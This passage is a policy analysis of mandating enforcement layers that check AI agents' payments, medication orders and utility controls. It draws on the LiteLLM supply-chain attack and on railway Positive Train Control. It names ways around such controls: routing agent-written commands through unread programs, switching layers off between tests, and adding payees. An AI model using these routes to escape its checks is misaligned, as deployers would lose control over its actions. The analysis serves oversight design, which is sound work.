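### A compromised gateway

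An enforcement layer can also give attackers a way in. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that companies' software uses to send requests to AI models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM containing code that stole passwords and access keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says these versions were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through a compromised security scanner that the project used when preparing new versions.

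*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that LiteLLM had over 95 million downloads a month. At that average rate, it would be downloaded about 88,000 times in 40 minutes, although many downloads are automatic repeats and some would have been of older versions. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, said it was one of thousands of organisations affected by the attack.

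LiteLLM mainly manages access to models, not agents' actions, but an enforcement layer can be attractive to attackers for the same reason. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* explains that such gateways gather many keys and cloud passwords in one place. A good enforcement layer deliberately gathers credentials too, to keep them from the agent. Whoever controls the bank's layer can make payments without the agent. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the layer a credential that works only for approved payees, and by keeping a separate limit in the payment system.

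Deployers can also control when they update. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-to-run package were unaffected because it specified exact versions of its components instead of fetching the newest ones. Waiting would also have protected CrowdStrike's customers, but they had no way to delay the update. However, deployers who wait also go longer without urgent repairs.

### Dependencies that deployers can't see

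Buying from different suppliers may not spread the risk. Three banks could choose three different layers that all run in the same cloud data centre and use the same service to check identities. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper published by Dubai's financial regulator with a Cambridge research initiative, warns that using varied direct suppliers can hide reliance on the same infrastructure, models and identity services. It adds that measures that protect one institution can increase disruption for others. For instance, if a layer's supplier announced a security breach, each bank using that layer might sensibly disconnect it, and together they could halt a large share of payments.

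According to the paper, no single firm or country can fully assess these risks. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), similarly warns that AI could increase risk to the whole financial system through shared digital infrastructure. Both warnings apply with or without a mandate, since banks can choose the same suppliers anyway. But a mandate would give regulators a reason to ask every bank which enforcement layer it uses and what that layer depends on.

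Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other financial firms to consider whether they rely too much on one technology supplier and to plan how they would leave suppliers that support important functions. European authorities also directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that authorities have reviewed how these suppliers manage the risks of the most advanced AI and have signalled more scrutiny. But DORA doesn't require a bank to use two suppliers, and a small company whose enforcement layer was popular with banks might not be designated as critical until after it had failed. DORA also doesn't cover utilities or hospitals.

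### Failing closed or failing open

When a layer breaks down, failing closed delays legitimate actions, and failing open lets dangerous ones through. Let q be the share of proposed actions that are dangerous, H the harm each would cause, and d the harm from delaying a legitimate action. Failing closed is better if:

q × H > (1 − q) × d

Suppose one supplier payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and would cost the bank €20,000. Unchecked payments would then cost the bank an average of €2 each. Delaying a genuine invoice for a few hours costs a few cents at most, so the bank should fail closed. Now suppose an agent approves card purchases in shops, and one in 10,000 is fraudulent and costs €200. Unchecked purchases cost an average of 2 cents each, while refusing a customer may cost the shop several euros in lost profit. Failing open is better here, though perhaps only for small purchases.

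This assumes that breakdowns happen by chance. If attackers can cause one, q rises sharply because they will send their fraudulent payments while the layer is down. A bank whose layer fails open therefore needs a simple backup limit that works without it. Citigroup's London desk had no such backup when a missing data feed disabled its soft limit.

In a hospital, d differs greatly between patients and grows with time. A routine prescription can wait an hour, but treatment for a severe infection can't. The best option is usually to stop the agent and let doctors enter orders themselves, with the records system's ordinary dose warnings still working. That is possible only if the layer sits between the agent and the records system, because a check built into the records system would also stop the doctors if it failed closed.

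Hospitals also have to prepare for long breakdowns. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their usual systems, and that working without them is associated with more medical errors. A six-hour backup plan would have been too short for many of the services in their study. When an attack forces a hospital to work this way, it does so for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of $10 million, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*.

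### Small utilities and hospitals

Nobody seems to have published reliable figures for what an enforcement layer costs a rural water company or a community hospital. The software may be free, but someone has to write the rules, test them, install updates and deal with the actions the layer holds. Rubinlake found that even changing a rule in Microsoft's toolkit requires a software developer.

Much of this work takes about as long in a small organisation as in a large one. Suppose it takes a quarter of an engineer's time, at €20,000 a year. A water company with 300,000 customers would pay about 7 cents per customer, and one with 2,000 customers would pay €10. The small company may also have no engineer to assign. It would then have to buy a managed service and depend on the supplier for everything, so the burden on small deployers and the danger of lock-in are largely the same problem.

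A simpler measure would be better for some operators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) describes a project to help small and rural operators of essential services, with findings due after 10 December. Its organisers think most security advice suits large companies that want to protect data, while a small water company mainly needs to keep the water running. They suggest that small operators may gain more from sound engineering and fewer connections than from additional security products, and should practise working without the internet.

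A mandate that applied only to agents able to change a critical system would fit this advice. A small utility could comply at no cost by not connecting agents to its pumps. That will be harder if equipment makers build AI into the controls, as CISA and its partners expect, because new pumps may then come with agents already installed.

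## How a requirement could be written

The wording of a law would largely determine whether it protected a small water company's customers or only added to the company's costs. Legislators would have to decide which agents to cover, who must comply, what counts as a safeguard and how to check it. American railways offer some evidence on these choices, because Congress required them to install an automatic check on train drivers.

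### Positive Train Control

Positive Train Control (PTC) works on top of a railway's ordinary signals. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026), PTC continuously calculates a safe braking distance from the train's speed and weight, the slope of the track and other factors. If the train is about to break a speed limit or enter track it has no permission to use, PTC warns the driver. If the driver doesn't respond in time, PTC applies the brakes, and the driver can't release them until the train has stopped.

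Congress passed the law in October 2008, weeks after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018), the original deadline was the end of 2015, but Congress moved it to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions. By June 2018, PTC was running on 66% of the freight routes that needed it but only 2% of the passenger network. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020), the American rail safety regulator, announced two days before the final deadline that PTC was running on all 57,536 required route miles. In the meantime, two fatal Amtrak accidents happened on track where railways were still installing it.

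In 2009 the regulator expected PTC to cost more than $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain, and to prevent about $90 million of harm a year. Maintenance alone would cost more than nine times the harm prevented. The installation estimate later rose to about $14 billion, and the government provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans. Defenders can reply that averages of past accidents understate the harm from rare disasters, such as a chlorine leak in a city. The running costs may also be bearable. GAO's *Positive Train Control Costs*, a survey by Congress's audit office, found that PTC took a small share of most commuter railways' operating costs in 2022, though the railways expected that share to rise.

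It is less clear how many accidents PTC has prevented. *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), from the NTSB, America's transport accident investigator, counts more than 150 accidents over 50 years that PTC could have prevented. They killed almost 300 people, or about six a year. These figures measure the danger before PTC, not the effect of installing it. Railways now report how often PTC probably prevented an accident, but they make that judgement themselves.

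PTC is also an example of a required safeguard that fails closed. If a train's PTC doesn't start, the train generally may not leave and rely on signals alone. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) reports that in 2023 faults outside the train's equipment prevented PTC from starting on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains. The regulator proposed letting trains run for 24 hours after a widespread failure, under speed limits and other restrictions, and then only very slowly. A law on agents could also allow a fallback that becomes stricter with time. This would keep services going but give the deployer a reason to repair the layer quickly.

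### Which agents the law covers

A law could cover whole sectors, particular systems or particular actions. A rule for every agent in a hospital would include agents that only schedule cleaners. A rule for critical systems requires someone to decide which systems are critical, and under the early grid standards, some companies named few when the choice was theirs. It would be more precise to list actions with serious consequences, such as releasing a payment, changing a medication order or operating a circuit breaker. The sector's regulator would write the list, and the requirement would apply to any agent technically able to carry out one of these actions, whether or not the deployer intended it to.

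Deployers would look for ways to avoid whatever condition triggers the requirement. Congress required positive train control (PTC) on lines with regular passenger trains and on busy freight lines that carried gases toxic to inhale. Railways could avoid the requirement on some freight lines by rerouting the gases, and the regulator eventually allowed this. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that such a change would remove the requirement from 10,000 of the original 70,000 miles.

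Some ways of avoiding the requirement would be welcome. For example, a utility that disconnects its agent from the circuit breakers to escape the law has removed the danger. But a utility might instead have the agent write commands that an ordinary program carries out without anyone reading them. The law should treat those commands as the agent's own actions.

Supporters and opponents of a mandate could probably agree to exempt agents that cannot carry out any listed action. People who want agents kept out of some systems could use the same list to specify which ones.

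### Who has to comply

The deployer decides what its agent can reach, so it should have the main duty. But the deployer may not own the protected system. A small bank, for example, may send its payments through another company's system.

A requirement could divide responsibility among companies, as the rules for positive train control (PTC) do. The railway that controls the track reports on the system's performance for itself and for the other railways that use the track, and all of these railways' locomotives must be able to communicate with the system. In banking, the deployer could be responsible for the agent and its limits, and the payment company could be responsible for refusing any request from the agent that lacks the enforcement layer's approval. The developer would have to disclose which systems and tools its agent can use.

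Supporters of all three positions could accept that one named organisation must be responsible for each agent, because every kind of rule is weaker if a bank and its suppliers can blame one another.

### Two sample clauses

A requirement that names a device doesn't guarantee the result. In 2013, a commuter train in New York entered a curve with a 30 mph limit at 82 mph and derailed, killing four people. The line's automatic control system was designed to keep trains apart and didn't limit speed on the curve. The PTC law instead names four kinds of accident that an automatic system must be designed to prevent, including derailments from excessive speed, and lets railways choose the technology.

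In the two clauses below, a "listed action" is one on the regulator's list. A prescriptive clause might read:

> A deployer must place an enforcement layer between an AI agent and any system on which the agent can carry out a listed action. The layer must check each listed action against written limits before the action takes effect. The agent must not be able to bypass the layer or change the limits. If the layer fails, the agent must stop.

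A performance clause might read:

> A deployer must prevent its AI agents from exceeding written limits on listed actions. It may choose any safeguard. It must show by testing, every year and after each significant change, that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts to exceed the limits succeed.

Both clauses depend on written limits for a short list of actions, and that is probably as much as all sides would accept. The sides would still disagree about whether the law should say what enforces the limits.

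Koch proposes a useful format in which each limit specifies who is acting, the type of action, what it affects, which conditions must hold, what the layer should decide, what record it must keep and who is accountable. Under this format, "large payments need approval" would be too vague to count as a limit.

### Three deployers

At a rural electric cooperative, a small utility owned by its customers, an agent drafts work orders for repair crews and a supervisor approves them. Neither clause applies, because the agent can't operate any equipment.

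That is reasonable for the grid but may not protect the crew enough. If an order wrongly says that a line is disconnected, a supervisor who signs dozens a day may not notice. A layer could catch the mistake by comparing each order with the switching records. But if crews always test a line before they touch it, they will catch the same mistake and many others without new software.

If the law covered the whole electricity sector instead of listed actions, both clauses would require too much. The prescriptive clause would make the cooperative buy an enforcement layer that had almost nothing to block. Under the rule for reliability tests given earlier, the performance clause would require about 3,000 trials without a failure.

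Both clauses are much better suited to a mid-sized bank whose agent releases payments. The prescriptive clause would require the kind of layer described earlier. That is too strict if the agent also approves small card purchases, because stopping those during a breakdown can cost more than the fraud it prevents.

The performance clause would let the bank rely on limits already built into its payment system, and a program could easily generate the 3,000 test payments. But under either clause, the bank could comply with a limit as high as €10 million, and the agent could add a fraudster to the list of payees. To close these gaps, the regulator would have to cap the limit the bank can set and include changes to the payee list among the listed actions.

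In a hospital where an agent changes medication orders, either clause would catch a tenfold overdose if each drug had a maximum dose, but neither would catch the wrong drug at a normal dose. To catch that error, the law would also have to require a doctor's approval for any change of drug, which would have all the weaknesses of human approval.

The prescriptive clause is too strict if the hospital treats every limit as absolute. A cancer patient who is used to strong painkillers may need a dose that would be dangerous for most people. The layer should hold that order for a doctor to review instead of refusing it.

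The performance clause requires tests that a small hospital would struggle to design. If the hospital spread 3,000 trials over 600 drugs, each drug would get five, far too few to show that the drug's limit works in every case. The supplier of the records system could test the limits once for many hospitals, much as a manufacturer tests a medical device. Each hospital would then have to test only its own settings and connections.

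### What independence means

At a minimum, the agent should be unable to change its own limits or reach the protected system without going through the layer. All sides could accept this degree of independence, since even some opponents of a mandate recommend a layer outside the model. Requiring deployers to buy the layer from another company would be much more contentious, and less useful.

Deciding who inside the deployer may loosen a limit is harder. Wu and colleagues describe a design with two levels of rules, where the lower level can add conditions but never weaken the upper one. A bank's risk department could write the upper level and let the accounts team write the lower. The design also allows an action only if all required information is valid, so missing or outdated information blocks it. At Citigroup, a missing data feed had the opposite effect on the soft limit.

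Two railway accidents abroad show why this matters. The Congressional Research Service reports that after a deadly derailment in Japan in 2005, an audit found that the automatic brakes on many curves were set to trigger at speeds too high to prevent derailments. After 79 passengers died on a speeding train in Spain in 2013, investigators found that someone had turned off its control system because it wasn't working properly.

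For actions that can kill, the law could also require a separate source, such as a second pressure gauge, for the most important facts. Requiring this for every invoice would be excessive.

### Testing whether the layer works

An inspector can easily confirm that a deployer has an enforcement layer, but to learn whether it works, someone has to try forbidden actions that will do no harm if they succeed. At the bank, the tester could try a payment above the limit to an account they control. At the hospital, they could try to order an overdose for a fictional patient. At a utility, they should use a disconnected or simulated breaker.

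The tests should be unannounced, because companies that know the date can prepare, as some do before payment card inspections. Suppose a team switches its layer off for a total of 5% of the year, at scattered times. An inspector who tests it once at a random moment has a 5% chance of finding it off. With n tests at random times, the chance of finding it off at least once is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With one test a week, or 52 a year, this is about 93%. A program could run the tests, provided the people who operate the agent don't control that program.

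The tester should try every route to the protected system, not just the official one. Some tests should withhold data the layer needs, to see whether it then blocks the action. Others should use unusual but legitimate actions, because a layer that blocks everything would pass a test that used only forbidden ones. If people review the actions the layer holds, the tester should also send the reviewers some dangerous requests.

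Laboratory tests can't replace this. Wu and colleagues ran 34 fixed cases and 15 further checks on their software, and all gave the expected result. But they state that conforming to their design doesn't show that every action passes through the check, that the information the check uses is true, or that the system carries out the approved action correctly.

Railways again show how an enforcement layer can fall short. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) describes seven collisions since February 2024 where drivers had to go slowly enough to stop within half the distance they could see, and never faster than 20 mph. Positive train control can often enforce only the 20 mph maximum. Five of the seven trains were going at 20 mph or less when they collided, so enforcing that maximum would not have prevented those collisions.

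The regulator's investigations are preliminary, but it names excessive reliance on PTC as a frequent factor. It also found too few realistic tests of how crews drive in these conditions. This is some of the best evidence for the worry about false assurance. It shows that a deployer should test the people along with the safeguard, though it doesn't show that PTC made railways more dangerous overall.

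Supporters of each position have reason to accept such tests. A performance rule is meaningless without them. A prescriptive rule encourages deployers to comply only for show, and tests can reveal whether the required controls work. Mandatory approval relies on reviewers paying attention, which tests can also check.

### Records and reports

Every position also needs a log of what agents did. For each listed action an agent proposed, the log should include the decision, the rule behind it and the result.

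Reports to a regulator are more controversial, as the dispute over SB 833 showed. PTC offers a fairly modest model. The Federal Register's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024) explains that railways report how often the system failed to start, was cut out or malfunctioned, and which part caused the problem. They also report how many accidents the system probably prevented and what they are doing to reduce failures. The regulator could have gone back to two reports a year but kept four so that it could notice trends sooner and send inspectors where failures were rising.

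A deployer could report how many actions its layer blocked, held and wrongly stopped, how long the layer was out of service, and the results of its tests. It should also report each use of an exception. The regulator could publish only combined figures to protect confidential details.

These figures would miss faults that nobody recorded. NASA runs a confidential system for railway workers to report close calls. For a study of PTC, NASA telephoned workers who had reported a related event and asked up to 45 questions about failures, training and how people used PTC. A similar scheme could collect reports of near misses that bank or hospital employees might not want to report to their managers.

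### Protection from liability

Deployers would like compliance to protect them from being sued, but complete protection would remove much of their reason to do more than the minimum. Suppose a water company has installed the required layer, and a second pressure gauge costing €5,000 a year would prevent another €20,000 of harm to its customers. If the company no longer had to compensate customers for that harm, it would gain nothing by buying the gauge.

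If compliance gave no legal protection, a deployer would still be unsure what a court might expect. As a compromise, courts could presume that a compliant deployer took reasonable care, but only against the dangers its limits cover. To qualify, the deployer would have to show recent test results and complete logs. A certificate shouldn't be enough, since Knight Capital's chief executive signed one a few months before its trading loss. An injured person could still win by showing that the deployer knew of a gap and ignored it.

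At a minimum, all sides could accept a provision that lets a court consider compliance as evidence of reasonable care, though many deployers will want stronger protection.

### Whether the layer is worth its cost

A regulator should require a layer only where it prevents more harm than it causes. Over a year, the test is:

D × b × H > C + W × d

The left side is the expected harm prevented. D is the number of dangerous actions the agent proposes that no other safeguard would stop, b is the share of them the layer blocks, and H is the average harm each would cause, including harm to outsiders. On the right side, C is the cost of the layer, W is the number of legitimate actions it wrongly stops, and d is the harm from each wrongful stop.

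Wrongly stopping an action can cause harm. Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026) note in *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* that PTC can significantly disrupt railways when it stops or slows trains unnecessarily.

Suppose the bank's agent proposes four dangerous payments a year, the layer blocks 75% of them, and each would cost €50,000. The layer prevents €150,000 of harm a year. It costs €60,000 a year, and the 2,000 payments it wrongly holds cost €15 each, or €30,000 in total. The net benefit is €60,000 a year, so the layer passes. The next table changes one input at a time. All the numbers are invented.

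| Input | First guess | Range tried | Net benefit at the lowest value | Net benefit at the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous payments a year (D) | 4 | 0.4 to 40 | −€75,000 | €1,410,000 |
| Share blocked (b) | 75% | 50% to 95% | €10,000 | €100,000 |
| Harm from each (H) | €50,000 | €25,000 to €100,000 | −€15,000 | €210,000 |
| Cost of the layer (C) | €60,000 | €40,000 to €100,000 | €80,000 | €20,000 |
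| Payments wrongly held (W) | 2,000 | 500 to 5,000 | €82,500 | €15,000 |
| Harm from each wrong hold (d) | €15 | €5 to €40 | €80,000 | €10,000 |

The number of dangerous payments a year (D) decides the result, and the layer is worth having if D is more than 2.4. D has the widest range because it is the hardest input to estimate. For the other inputs, the bank can test how many forbidden payments the layer blocks, ask suppliers for prices, and count wrong holds by running the layer in shadow mode. In a hospital, a wrong hold could matter more, because delaying treatment can injure a patient.

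One bank can't learn D quickly by itself. If the true figure is four dangerous payments a year, the bank would expect to see only two in six months, and would have about a 14% chance of seeing none. Fifty similar banks would see about 100 between them in that time. A regulator could therefore first require logs, reports and layers in shadow mode, then make blocking compulsory for each type of action once the pooled figures justified it. For actions that could kill many people, the regulator shouldn't wait for enough accidents to fill in the formula. It could require deployers to keep agents away from the controls for those actions until a tested layer was available.
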